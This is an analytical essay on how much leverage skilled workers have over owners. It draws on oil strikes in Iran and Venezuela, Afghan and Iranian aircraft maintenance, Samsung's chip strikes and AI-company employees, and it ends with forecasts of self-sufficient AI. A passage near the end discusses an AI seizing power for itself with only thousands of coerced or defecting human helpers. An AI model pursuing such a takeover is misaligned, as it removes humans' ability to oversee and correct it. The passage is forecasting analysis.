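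The oil strikes were one of several causes of the ruler's fall. Huge crowds were demonstrating, staff of the national airline and many other workers had also walked out, and the army eventually stopped defending the government. But the government took most of its foreign earnings from oil, so it was in a poor position to wait out the oil strikes. This is the clearest case in which operators helped to bring down a ruler, and they had a mass movement behind them.

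The Iranian staff went back to work for the new government, so their absence doesn't show how long replacing them would have taken. Most of the foreign managers and technicians did not return. An Iranian oil worker quoted in Time's *One Man's Word Is Law* said the foreigners had been paid enormous salaries for jobs "any one of us could have done". Later output doesn't show whether he was right, because Iran would have produced less even if every expert had stayed. The newspaper report *Outlook grim for ousted oil head* gave Iran's target in 1979 as 4 million barrels a day, two thirds of the level under the Shah.

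By 1980 the official level was 3.5 million, and MERIP (1980), a magazine on Middle Eastern politics, described reports that Iran was having trouble reaching even that. According to the reports, the missing technicians were one cause, along with floods, sabotage and an American boycott that had forced some plants to strip others for parts. MERIP warned that the reports were almost impossible to confirm.

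### Venezuela's state oil company, 2002–03

In December 2002, opponents of Venezuelan President Hugo Chávez began a general strike to force him from office. They relied above all on staff at the state oil company, PDVSA, which supplied half of the government's revenue. Fortune reported at the time that strike leaders claimed about 35,000 of the company's 40,000 employees took part.

Estimates of how far oil output fell vary by source. Output was 3.2 million barrels a day before the strike. Former staff quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *PDVSA workers oppose takeover of PDVSA by Chávez* said it had dropped to 340,000, independent analysts speaking to Fortune put it at 500,000, and Los Angeles Times' *Venezuela’s Oil Workers Moving On* later gave a low of 700,000. Even by the highest estimate, the strike had stopped 78 per cent of production.

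Chávez responded by replacing the strikers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Venezuela's oil strike may be over, but industry faces high hurdles* reported in February that he had fired as many as 12,000 of 38,000 employees. By May, PDVSA's president was saying that 18,000 of 33,000 employees had gone, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Leader says former PDVSA workers still hope to win battle*. He said they had abandoned their posts, which a strike leader denied. The trade publisher Hart Energy reported that PDVSA filled the gaps with retired employees, students, soldiers and people from nearby communities, and hired 5,000 more people on probation.

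These substitutes were more successful than many analysts had expected. Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that strikers and independent analysts put output at about 2 million barrels a day by March. The government claimed more, and the strikers had a reason to understate the recovery, so 2 million is probably a safe minimum. PDVSA had regained over 60 per cent of its former output within about four months of the strike's start, after losing nearly half its staff.

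The recovery hid some of the damage. Hart Energy reported that capacity had returned to 3.1 million barrels a day, but PDVSA had done this by drawing on its younger eastern fields. Several older fields in the west had suffered when they were shut in, and some had been sabotaged. An owner with easy work available can give it to less experienced staff and postpone the difficult work, but the difficult work will still need the experts who left.

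PDVSA had lost many of its skilled staff. The Los Angeles Times reported that the firings included 75 per cent of the company's engineers and 70 per cent of its research scientists, compared with half of its refinery employees. One former employee told the geology magazine GEO ExPro that the company put her and about 1,600 colleagues at its research arm up for dismissal at once. Others found work abroad, including a facilities planner who had moved to Saudi Arabia. He described the change as "an agreeable surprise", so PDVSA would have had trouble persuading him to return.

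Oilfields also depend on new wells to keep production steady, because pressure and output fall as oil is removed. An industry expert quoted in CorpWatch's *Venezuela* put this natural decline at 20 to 25 per cent. If that is an annual rate, a company producing 3.2 million barrels a day has to add between 640,000 and 800,000 barrels of daily capacity every year to maintain its output. The Christian Science Monitor's *Left turn* reported that PDVSA's working rigs had fallen from 120 to fewer than 40 in four years.

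By the middle of the decade PDVSA's recovery seemed to have stalled, and the Los Angeles Times called the loss of staff an important reason. Fortune (2026) describes the strike as the beginning of Venezuela's long decline as an oil producer. During the strike, PDVSA managers told the Fortune reporter that the country would eventually lose the expertise it needed to maintain production.

The managers were probably right that the firings would do slow damage, but the timing suggests other causes did more. Output stayed mostly between 2 and 3 million barrels a day for more than a decade and did not fall below 1 million until 2019. By then the oil price had crashed, the government had spent years taking money out of the company instead of investing it, and the United States had imposed sanctions. Experienced engineers might have slowed the decline, but they couldn't have drilled wells without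 money or sold oil to customers who feared sanctions.

The slow damage did not help the strikers. Chávez came out of the strike with more control over PDVSA than before and stayed in office until he died in 2013. Lost output gives workers leverage only if it comes while the ruler can still stop it by making a concession.

### Iran's F-14 fighters after 1979

Iran ordered 80 F-14 fighters from the United States in the 1970s and had received 79 by the 1979 revolution. The aircraft were among the most complex in the world, and American technicians did much of the demanding maintenance until they left that year. After Iranian students seized the American embassy in November, the United States also stopped supplying parts.

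Iran's F-14 fleet shrank, but Iran used the planes throughout its war with Iraq, from 1980 to 1988, and was still flying some forty years after the Americans left. Nobody outside Iran knows exactly how many worked at any one time, and estimates for the war years range from fewer than ten to several dozen. Iran reportedly flew 25 together over Tehran in 1985, just under a third of the number it had received.

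Spare parts helped a great deal. Iran had bought large stocks before the revolution, although its staff reportedly struggled at first to find parts in a computerised store that Americans had helped to run. Iran also took parts from aircraft that couldn't fly. If it wanted only 25 F-14s in the air, it had about two others to strip for each one it flew, ignoring those lost in the war. Smugglers brought in more parts, and Iranian workshops learned to make some. In 2007, the United States stopped selling surplus F-14 parts because it feared they would reach Iran.

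Iran also had people who could fit the parts. Many of the air force's own technicians had trained with the Americans and supported the revolution. They had about a year and a half between the revolution and Iraq's invasion to work out what they could do without American help. Losing the American experts therefore reduced the number of F-14s Iran could use, but didn't disarm the country.

### The Afghan air force after its contractors left, 2021

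The Afghan air force declined within weeks of losing its maintenance contractors. The United States had agreed with the Taliban in February 2020 to withdraw its troops and contractors from Afghanistan, and the maintenance contractors left in May and June 2021. *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (2021) reports that 77 per cent of the air force's UH-60 Black Hawk helicopters were ready to fly in April and May, but only 39 per cent in June. The share of AC-208 light attack aircraft ready to fly fell from 93 to 63 per cent. American advisers had predicted that no Afghan aircraft could stay effective in combat for more than "a few months" without contractors, according to Task & Purpose.

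Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, said that 60 per cent of the Black Hawks were grounded within months, according to *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by SIGAR, the American watchdog for reconstruction in Afghanistan. That is close to the June figure. But 23 per cent had been out of action while the contractors were still there, so the contractors' departure can explain at most 38 points of the June figure.

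SIGAR's *Afghan Air Forces* (2022) found that contractors did all the maintenance on the Afghan air force's Black Hawks, although 152 Afghans held Black Hawk maintenance posts. American advisers later corrected the number of actual Afghan Black Hawk maintainers to zero. Some people held maintenance posts only for the better pay. Those who did train got 600 hours of a course that usually takes about 900, and were to finish it at a centre in Kabul that opened late.

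The Afghans also had little chance to learn by doing the work. American advisers could fly only in aircraft that a mechanic with US credentials had approved, and Cunningham and Windrem, in *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force?*, say this effectively barred Afghans from working on those aircraft. The contractors kept the aircraft flying safely, but meanwhile the Afghans did not gain the tacit knowledge they would need later.

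The same air force depended much less on foreigners to maintain an older helicopter, the Russian-made Mi-17. Afghan mechanics had known it since the Soviet occupation and did 95 per cent of its maintenance. The advisers had expected them to be able to do all of it by 2019. Then the United States decided to replace the Mi-17 with the Black Hawk, partly because of tension with Russia and a shortage of Russian parts, and the expected date for self-sufficiency moved to 2030 at the earliest.

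Even good mechanics would have needed parts. A Pentagon report covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD* described a complete reliance on contractors to supply them and provide technical support. Contractors also ran the computerised inventory for the armed forces as a whole. Former officials told SIGAR that after the contractors left, Afghan staff had almost no way to see what was in the depots.

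After June, the contractors could advise their Afghan counterparts only remotely. This was a modest test of the idea, raised earlier in connection with AI, that experts could coach unskilled workers over a phone. The remote advice did not get the grounded aircraft flying again before the government fell on 15 August. But the mechanics had only weeks to try, while their side was losing the war, and an AI coach might be more patient and more available than a contractor on a video call.

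The war also wore out the aircraft. Dominguez (2021) reports that every type was flying at least 25 per cent past its recommended maintenance intervals, because the Afghans had lost most American air support and had to do more themselves. American airstrikes had fallen from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, well before the contractors left. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog* reports that the head of SIGAR attributed the drop in readiness to the withdrawal and the Taliban offensive together.

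The government fell for several reasons besides its grounded helicopters. Many soldiers had not been paid for months, commanders negotiated surrenders, and SIGAR describes a collapse in morale after the agreement with the Taliban. The grounded aircraft made these problems worse, because isolated bases depended on them for ammunition and for evacuating the wounded.

Iran and Afghanistan both lost American technicians, but Iran kept experienced technicians of its own, a large stock of parts and a government that lasted long enough to adapt. During the decisive campaign of the war, the Afghan air force lost the people who did the daily work on its Black Hawks. It might have done much better with ten quiet years. Its experience shows how badly an air force can suffer in the first two months, but not how long recovery would have taken.

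### Soviet specialists in China, 1960

In all six cases so far, the equipment was already working. In China, Soviet specialists were still helping to design and build factories, power stations and a nuclear weapons programme when the Soviet Union recalled them in July 1960. By China's count, about 1,390 people left within weeks, and Moscow cancelled 343 contracts and 257 joint technical projects. Many of the specialists took their plans with them.

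The Soviet specialists left some plants half built, and others stood idle because Chinese engineers lacked drawings or parts. But the Soviet Union had already delivered a lot of equipment and trained thousands of Chinese engineers. At Lanzhou, where it had supplied much of a uranium enrichment plant, Chinese staff finished the installation and produced weapons-grade uranium in early 1964. China tested its first nuclear bomb that October, a little over four years after the specialists left.

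Nobody knows when China would have finished the bomb with Soviet help, so the length of the delay is uncertain. The effect on ordinary industry is even harder to measure, because the withdrawal came during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous campaign to industrialise quickly. Famine and economic collapse would have halted many projects anyway, and the Chinese leadership had a motive to blame its own failures on the Soviets.

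China did not give way in the ideological quarrel that had led to the withdrawal, and its relations with the Soviet Union got worse. The case fits the theory that stopping work before completion can do the owner serious harm. It also shows that an owner may accept such harm rather than make a political concession. Once China could finish the most important projects itself, the Soviet Union could not use the same threat again.

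### What made substitutes quick or slow

The table summarises the seven cases. "Recovery" means recovery with substitutes, so it doesn't include strikers who went back.

| Case | Who left | Output afterwards | Recovery | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal, 1956 | 59% of pilots | About the same number of ships a week | Days | Egypt kept the canal |
| US air traffic control, 1981 | 66% of controllers | About half of flights at first | 75–83% of traffic within two months; full staffing after about 11 years | The strikers lost their jobs and their union |
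| Iranian oil, 1978–79 | 37,000 workers | 25% of normal at first | None | The Shah fell |
| Venezuelan oil, 2002–03 | About 55% of staff gone by May 2003 | 11–22% of normal at the lowest point | Over 60% of output in about four months | Chávez gained control of PDVSA |
| Iran's F-14s, from 1979 | American technicians | Perhaps a third of the fleet usable | Partial, over years | Iran kept a smaller fleet |
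| Afghan Black Hawks, 2021 | Everyone who maintained them | 39% ready to fly, down from 77% | None before the collapse | The government fell |
| Chinese industry, 1960 | About 1,390 Soviet specialists | Many projects stopped | About four years for the bomb | China made no concession |

**Replacement time.** The share of staff who left is a poor guide to the damage. Air traffic control and PDVSA both lost more than half of their staff, but air traffic control soon handled at least 75 per cent of its normal traffic, while PDVSA's output fell to at most 22 per cent of its normal level. One likely reason is that the American supervisors stayed at work and could do the controllers' jobs. PDVSA's managers helped to lead the strike, so the company had to find retirees and soldiers to fill in, which took months.

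A ship without a pilot has to wait, and so does an aircraft without a controller. The strikers in both cases had little leverage, even though the unattended running time was close to zero, because the replacement time was almost as short.

**Spare parts.** Parts mattered most for the aircraft and hardly at all for the canal, because guiding a ship doesn't use up parts. For Iran, they turned a sudden loss of support into a slow decline. Parts shortages can also make the loss of skilled staff look more important than it was. Iran's oil industry had to strip some plants to run others partly because foreign technicians had left, but the boycott would have caused shortages even if they had all stayed.

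The Suez pilots could be replaced despite their tacit knowledge, even though steering a supertanker with inches of water beneath it takes years to learn. The few experts who stayed could guide the largest ships and teach the newcomers. The Afghan air force had almost nobody who could do the same for its Black Hawks. For a power base, the number of experts who leave may matter less than whether anyone who can teach remains.

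In Venezuela, the loss of the skilled staff's knowledge mattered more at difficult oil fields than at easy ones, and more after several years than after several months. If data centres are similar, a substitute crew might keep the machines running for a while but struggle with rare faults and major upgrades.

The cases differed in how much outside help was available. Egypt could recruit pilots from the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Germany because not every country supported the walkout. Iran bought parts through smugglers. The Afghan government's only patron was the one that left, and China in 1960 had no other country willing to supply nuclear technology. A ruler without foreign rivals would have nobody abroad to ask for replacements, but also no foreign government that could order its specialists home.

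Governments ordered the departures from the Afghan air force and from China, so these weren't strikes. A government can withdraw a whole workforce on the same day without the workers having to coordinate. It also decides what to demand, and the specialists may have no say. The strongest threat to a power base might therefore come from a foreign state that controls a few indispensable engineers. That would be a check on the ruler, but the people under the ruler might not be able to use it.

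Of the four groups of workers who acted, or appeared to act, for themselves, only Iran's oil workers got the political result they wanted. The other three each faced a government that was willing to bear a temporary loss and had somewhere to look for substitutes.

### Famous cases are not a fair sample

These seven stoppages are a biased sample because they are famous. Hardly anyone writes about a factory that loses half its technicians and carries on as usual, and leaving out such cases makes skilled staff look more important than they are. But a strong enough threat may never lead to a stoppage. If engineers say they will leave and the owner gives in the same afternoon, any record will show only a pay rise or a change of policy, so the sample also misses some of the staff's successes. Nobody knows which omission has the larger effect, so one success among four groups of workers doesn't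 mean that such actions succeed a quarter of the time.

Workers also choose when to stop work. Iran's oil workers struck when the government was already in trouble, which probably increased the strike's effect. Employers can also time a dispute, by preparing substitutes before they refuse a demand. Many of the output figures come from one side of a dispute, and both sides had reasons to exaggerate.

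In every case the substitutes were people, who each had to learn the job separately. This is the largest difference from an automated power base. The United States put almost 28,000 candidates through a screening programme over about a decade to rebuild its force of controllers. An AI system that could do the job safely could be copied to every control centre at once, so the replacement time would depend on how long the first one took to develop and test. Restarting an oil well or repairing a helicopter would also require skilled robots, and the owner would have to build enough of them beforehand.

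But the retirees who returned to PDVSA and the supervisors who took over from the controllers knew the work because they had done it as a job years before. An owner who had automated most of those jobs twenty years earlier would have few such people to call on.

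## Pressure by workers and engineers during the AI build-out

Bargaining theory suggests that builders have the most leverage while an owner is still waiting for equipment, and AI companies are now waiting for a lot of it. Chip workers at Samsung have already won very large bonuses, and construction unions in Arizona have won training and safety terms. But few workers in the supply chain have sought any control over what AI is used for, and the people who have come closest to getting it are employees of technology companies.

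### Turbine and transformer workers

Ben Carroll, who organises workers in the American South for the Southern Workers Assembly, thinks workers have leverage over the AI build-out that they haven't used. In Jacobin's *Workers Have a Secret Weapon Against the AI Build-Out* (2026), he argues that data centres depend on gas turbines for electricity and on large transformers to change its voltage. Three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries) supply over 75 per cent of the world's gas turbines. Their main American plants are close together, and customers have already ordered years of output, so a stoppage at one plant could delay data centres across the country.

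The turbine plants employ few people relative to their importance. Jacobin (2026) reports over 2,500 workers at GE Vernova in Greenville, South Carolina, around 1,500 at Siemens Energy in Charlotte, North Carolina, and over 500 at Mitsubishi in Savannah, Georgia. Together they employ about 4,500 people, half the number of construction jobs Oracle's representatives claimed for the Abilene data centre alone. A large turbine produces 100 to 400 megawatts, so a site of Abilene's size would need three to twelve of them.

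The Charlotte figure of 1,500 people is misleading. Carroll himself says that Siemens Energy stopped making gas turbines there in 2020 and announced only in February 2026 that it would start again. Few of those people can have been building new gas turbines when he wrote, which leaves about 3,000 at the other two plants. All three companies also have factories outside the United States, so these towns produce much less than 75 per cent of the world's supply. Carroll also names several transformer plants between Virginia and South Carolina but gives no headcounts.

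His claim of a long backlog is better supported. He says gas turbine orders run into 2030, and *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) gives a wait of five to seven years for a large turbine, which means delivery between 2031 and 2033. On either timeline, a customer who lost a place in the queue could not quickly get another turbine.

But a backlog also protects the manufacturer. If the Greenville plant stopped for a month, customers who had already waited four years would probably wait another month, and GE Vernova would get most of its money later. The data centre owners might lose much more, but they don't employ the turbine workers, so they could only press GE Vernova to settle or look for power elsewhere. Many are already buying smaller turbines adapted from jet engines. Carroll also reports that the White House was considering moving American data centre companies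 ahead of GE Vernova's foreign customers. A government that can reorder the queue can protect a favoured owner from a shortage by making other customers wait.

Turbine workers may also keep some leverage because a turbine's hottest parts wear out and need replacing every few years, often with parts from the same manufacturer.

So far this is an organising plan. Carroll describes recruiting activists to take jobs in the plants and form committees, with the aim of a general strike on 1 May 2028. He reports no strike or concession at any turbine plant. The manufacturers are spending heavily to expand, so the shortage may have eased by the time the workers are ready to use it.

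### Samsung's chip workers in 2024 and 2026

Samsung Electronics is a better test, because its workers threatened the company twice in two years, with very different results. Most of the workers involved were operators rather than builders, but the memory chips they make go into data centres that other people are still building.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main demand | A 5.6% pay rise, against 5.1% offered | 15% of operating profit for bonuses, with no cap |
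| Participation | 5,000 to 6,500 strikers | About 48,000 planned to strike |
| Action | A 25-day walkout | A rally and missed night shift; an 18-day strike called off |
| Effect on production | None expected, according to Samsung | Down 58% in one division and 18% in another for one shift, according to the union |
| Result | No concessions | A share of chip profits for ten years and an average pay rise of 6.2% |

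The 2024 strike was the first in Samsung's history. The New York Times' *Samsung employees return to work after strike fails to win concessions* (2024) reported that roughly 6,500 people took part, from a union of more than 31,000. The union sent them back because they could not afford to stay out without pay. The strike was over half a percentage point, according to Daum's *Samsung Electronics employees to resume work after 25-day walkout*. The Asia Business Daily's *'Real Strike' Looms as Samsung Union Grows More Hardline* puts participation at about 5,000 and adds that lost production mattered less because the chip industry was just emerging from a downturn.

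By 2026, demand from AI data centres had made memory chips scarce. Samsung's first-quarter operating profit rose eightfold to 57.2 trillion won ($38 billion), according to the Associated Press article *Samsung’s union puts off strike after reaching last-minute wage deal with management*. A new law had also reduced unions' liability for strike damage. In the earlier model's terms, both the value of output and the replacement time had risen, since Samsung could not easily replace tens of thousands of people.

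On 23 April many Samsung workers attended a rally and then skipped the night shift. According to union figures in Reuters' *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (2026), production fell 58 per cent in the foundry business, which makes chips to other companies' designs, and 18 per cent in memory. Reuters got no comment from Samsung. TrendForce's *Samsung’s May Strike Seen Disrupting Up to 4% of DRAM Output* (2026) shows that the figures measure how many wafers moved through the fabs that night. A wafer takes months to become finished chips, so Samsung could probably make up some of the loss.

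The memory lines thus kept more than 80 per cent of their normal wafer movement for eight hours while many of their staff were away. An engineer cited by TrendForce warned that machines would gradually drop out of operation in a longer strike. According to Korean press reports, restarting and stabilising the lines after an 18-day strike was expected to take two to three weeks, bringing the total disruption to 32 to 39 days. The earlier model leaves out restart time and so understates the leverage of fab operators.

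The state intervened before the strike could begin. The prime minister said the strike might cause up to 100 trillion won ($66 billion) of economic damage, and officials threatened to use emergency powers to force a settlement. A court ordered the union to keep enough staff at work to prevent damage to equipment and materials. The union could still have stopped much of Samsung's production, but it could no longer legally threaten to let the fabs deteriorate.

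Samsung settled 90 minutes before the deadline. According to Reuters' *Samsung shares soar as strike averted* (2026), about 10.5 per cent of the chip division's operating profit will go to special bonuses, paid in shares for at least ten years if the division meets profit targets. *Samsung chip workers vote to accept $340,000 average bonus* (Tom's Hardware) reports a further 1.5 per cent in cash.

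*Samsung Workers’ Fight Is Just Beginning* (Hong, 2026) credits these gains to a credible strike threat. The failure in 2024 supports this explanation, but Samsung also had far more money to share in 2026. And according to the union, as reported by DW, its rival SK Hynix had paid bonuses more than three times as large the year before.

Samsung may have agreed to pay more than the strike would have cost. Tom's Hardware reports that the bonuses could reach about 40 trillion won in 2026, while the union had estimated the damage from a strike at 20 to 30 trillion. The comparison is rough because Samsung would have paid some bonuses anyway and can pay most of these in shares. Samsung also had reason to fear losing customers or facing the same threat again the next year.

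The settlement divided the workforce. Some memory workers could expect 600 million won ($400,000), a hundred times what staff who make phones and televisions could expect. About 74 per cent of voters in the largest union approved the deal, compared with about 21 per cent in a smaller union of mostly non-chip staff. Resentment led to slowdowns in the foundry and packaging divisions, where managers reportedly could not get decisions made on major projects.

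In June, Fan (2026) reported in *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks* that the largest union had then lost so many members that it no longer represented a majority of staff. By November, some employees were forming a sixth union, according to Yonhap's *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts* (2026). By paying the people who are hardest to replace, an owner may therefore weaken the whole workforce's ability to act together, even unintentionally.

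### Whether a costly factory protects its workers

Carroll also argues that expensive plants are good places to organise, because a company that has spent $13.9 billion on one, as Toyota did in North Carolina, will stay there despite labour unrest. This hold-up argument about sunk investment is right but incomplete, because a factory ties its owner to a place more than to the people or products inside it. Siemens Energy kept its Charlotte plant but stopped making gas turbines there for about six years.

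The owner can also build the next factory elsewhere. Shortly before the planned Samsung strike, The Asia Business Daily's *Business Community on High Alert Ahead of Unprecedented General Strike* reported fears that labour disputes would push chip investment out of South Korea. The business figures who voiced these fears wanted to discourage the strike, and the evidence since has been mixed. DW reported plans for a $1.5 billion Samsung plant in Vietnam, but Samsung was also planning a large chip investment in Honam, in south-west South Korea. The union objected to that project, with 80 per cent opposed, according to Fan (2026), *Samsung's Honam semiconductor investment faces union pushback as 80% oppose project*.

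The most serious objection to Carroll's claim is that the owner could stay and automate. Samsung (2026) announced on 1 March that it would turn all its manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030. *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union’s Leverage* (Saleem) presents the plan as a response to the costly bonus dispute. But Samsung announced it nearly two months before the April rally, and companies have many other reasons to automate.

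According to Saleem, Samsung is sharing live data from its fabs with about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, so that they can diagnose faults without sending someone to the site. It is also feeding the data into an AI system meant to improve yields and detect defects. If this works, Samsung will need fewer of its own process engineers and fewer visits from its suppliers' specialists.

The bonus agreement runs until 2035, five years past Samsung's target for automation, but a promise to share profits with employees does not guarantee their jobs. It could even make automation easier for some of them to accept, because if the bonus fund stays at the same share of profit while the workforce shrinks, each remaining worker gets more.

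### Construction workers at chip factories

TSMC and local construction unions disagreed over who should build the company's fab in Arizona. In July 2023 TSMC postponed the start of production from late 2024 to 2025, and its chairman blamed a shortage of workers with the right skills, according to Fortune (2023). The company was seeking visas for about 500 Taiwanese engineers. The unions replied that their members had built Intel's fabs for 40 years and had supplied every hour of labour TSMC requested. They accused TSMC of using the delay as an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign workers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AZ Union Fires Back at TSMC's 'Offensive' Claims of Unskilled U.S. Workers*.

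TSMC and the unions reached an agreement in December 2023 after months of negotiation. TSMC agreed to develop training programmes with the unions and to be open about safety, and a joint committee would meet every quarter to check compliance, according to Bloomberg's *TSMC, Labor Unions Reach Labor Accord for Phoenix Chip Site*. The agreement also covered site staffing and the installation of chipmaking machines, according to GPEC's *TSMC Arizona, AZBTC agree to workforce partnership* (2023). TSMC could still hire foreign workers with "specialized experience", according to TrendForce's *Resolution of Labor Dispute Paves the Way for Accelerated Equipment Installation* (2023).

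The unions won better access to jobs and safer conditions, while TSMC kept its source of substitute workers for the hardest work. The unions had only 3,000 members on site, about a quarter of the construction workforce. The fab was not yet producing chips, so there was no output to lose, and the two sides disagreed about whether the workforce had caused the delay.

Concrete lorry drivers caused a more direct stoppage in South Korea in June 2026. Chen (2026), in *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*, reported that a strike by their union had disrupted construction of fabs for Samsung and SK Hynix. Fresh concrete sets within hours, so a building site cannot stockpile it. The drivers needed no special knowledge of chips to delay fab construction, but existing fabs kept running.

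American construction unions have a strong reason not to stop work on data centres, since many of their members depend on it for their pay. These projects account for at least 40 per cent of the hours worked by members of a building trades council in central Ohio, and at least half for an electricians' union in the Washington area, according to Fortune (2026). The national federation had record membership in 2025. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that growing public opposition to AI puts these unions in a good position to demand job protection and a share of profits. It also describes blue-collar and white-collar workers on opposite sides of the dispute over data centres. Many of the workers who fear losing work to AI have no part in building the data centres, so they are less able to stop construction.

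### Demands for a say over automation

Hyundai's car workers in South Korea have asked for more control than Samsung's chip workers obtained. They and Kia's workers want guarantees that they will keep their jobs when Atlas, a humanoid robot, is introduced. The Hyundai union has said that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement", according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). It also wants up to 30 per cent of profit for bonuses. In July 2026 its members began a three-day partial strike that could have cost Hyundai more than 18.7 billion won an hour.

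A right to refuse robots, unlike a bonus, would stop the owner from shortening the replacement time without the workers' consent. It would change who makes later decisions, as the vote does in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, so an owner might resist it harder than a pay rise of equal cost. As of late July, workers had demanded this right but not won it.

Even a veto of this kind would apply only to Hyundai's own factories, so workers would have no say over a robot that Hyundai sold to an army. The Samsung agreement likewise put no limits on how customers may use the chips.

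### Employees of AI companies

AI engineers have less trouble finding out what they are building, and have shown they can act together quickly. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Within five days Altman was back, and all but one of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

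The threat to quit was unusually strong. Nearly all the staff joined in, and Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they could leave without losing their income. OpenAI could hardly have rebuilt its research staff before its rivals overtook it. But investors also wanted Altman back, and many employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. The staff used their leverage to restore a chief executive against the board that was supposed to oversee him, which shows that engineers with enough power to restrain a leader can also help a popular leader escape other checks.

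In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video for the American military, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google did not renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It withdrew that promise in 2025. The signatories could enforce the promise only by organising again, and by then many of them would have had to do so in a company with different priorities and more recruits to choose from.

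More than 1,100 employees of AI firms had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" when it launched in July 2026. Their signatures show that people at competing companies share a concern, and may help those who would consider stronger action find one another. But signatories who go to work as usual have not withheld any labor. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter with a specific demand and a believable account of what would happen if it refused.

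### Whether AI can replace the engineers

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. People also supervised the work that Claude led, so the figure doesn't mean that Anthropic could lose 26 per cent of its researchers and carry on as before.

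A walkout would probably do less immediate damage now than in February. A small group of managers and loyal staff might keep some projects going by supervising AI, much as supervisors kept American air traffic moving in 1981. But people still led about three quarters of the work, and the company would need someone who could notice Claude's mistakes.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found that this last task can be the difficult one. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

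Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be harsh judges when someone else answers their own question. These failures don't contradict Anthropic's figure, because a company's daily research includes many tasks that are better defined than a new conference paper. The two sources suggest that AI is replacing the people who write code and run experiments sooner than those who choose the questions and judge the answers.

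If a company with 770 researchers came to need only 50 of them, leverage would be concentrated in those 50, and the other 720 could no longer stop its work by leaving. Like a small crew of operators, the 50 could organise more easily but would also be cheaper to keep loyal, and the owner could choose them partly for their willingness to stay.

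## Forecasts of when AI could run and renew its own equipment

An AI company with only 50 human researchers would still need people elsewhere to keep its electricity on and make its next chips. Forecasters disagree by decades about when machines could do all of this work. Workers could lose their leverage much sooner, because an owner who still needs people may be able to manage without any particular group of them.

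### Self-sufficient AI and Cotra's three thresholds

In January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at nearly all cognitive work. Her test is whether AI systems and their machines could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. She thought AI might pass this test within five years and was more likely than not to pass it within ten.

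The test depends on what AI is doing as well as what it could do. AI able to run power stations might still fail the test if people had kept those jobs and few robots existed. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. Such a short delay is more plausible for AI companies than for power companies and mines, which often keep the same equipment for decades.

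In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three thresholds that any sector of the economy might cross. At *adequacy*, machines can produce at least some output without people. At *parity*, removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. At *supremacy*, removing the people would increase output.

According to Cotra, no major sector has reached even adequacy. If people stopped all farm work, the tractors would stand idle and the harvest would fall by 100 per cent. Without machines, it would probably fall by well over 90 per cent. The two losses add up to more than 100 per cent because farming depends on both people and machines. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner now adds expense without improving the computer's play.

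Cotra applies the thresholds to AI production, meaning the whole chain of chips, fabs, power plants and other equipment that makes and runs AI. The table illustrates the thresholds using invented figures, with normal output set at 100.

| Threshold reached | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 20 |
| Parity | 30 | 10 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

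Adequacy doesn't guarantee self-sufficiency. If the chain needs 20 units of output to replace worn-out equipment and its machines produce only 5, it will gradually run down and stop. Workers also keep some leverage at parity. In the table, a ruler at parity would still lose 70 per cent of output if everyone left, which could be disastrous if the ruler had a strong rival.

But a ruler would seldom lose everyone. If a power base needs 1,000 technicians and has 1,000 loyal ones willing to stay, it fails Cotra's test, yet nobody outside that group can stop it by refusing to work. The ruler also doesn't need to own the whole supply chain. Someone with a large stock of chips can do without a fab for years, and may be able to buy more chips from abroad. A power base could therefore need very few people long before AI was self-sufficient.

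In a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Asterisk, Cotra says it matters a great deal whether AI needs a million people or a thousand, because if it needs only hundreds or thousands, coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. She is talking about AI that seizes power for itself. A human ruler with money and police would probably find a thousand helpers more easily than such an AI would.

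She guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems, and she would like someone to map the supply chain and count them. If her guess is roughly right, the few hundred people who run a large data centre are a tiny fraction of those it depends on. Most of the others would have little leverage, because they are scattered across many countries and industries and may not know that their work supports AI.

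Cotra expects AI research to cross the thresholds first. She thinks adequacy in research is likely within a couple of years, with parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require making enough robots and other machines and putting AI to work in enough places. Her forecast for equipment therefore depends heavily on her forecast for research. At Anthropic, Claude's share of research work has grown quickly, but people still lead most of it.

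### Robot hands and repairs

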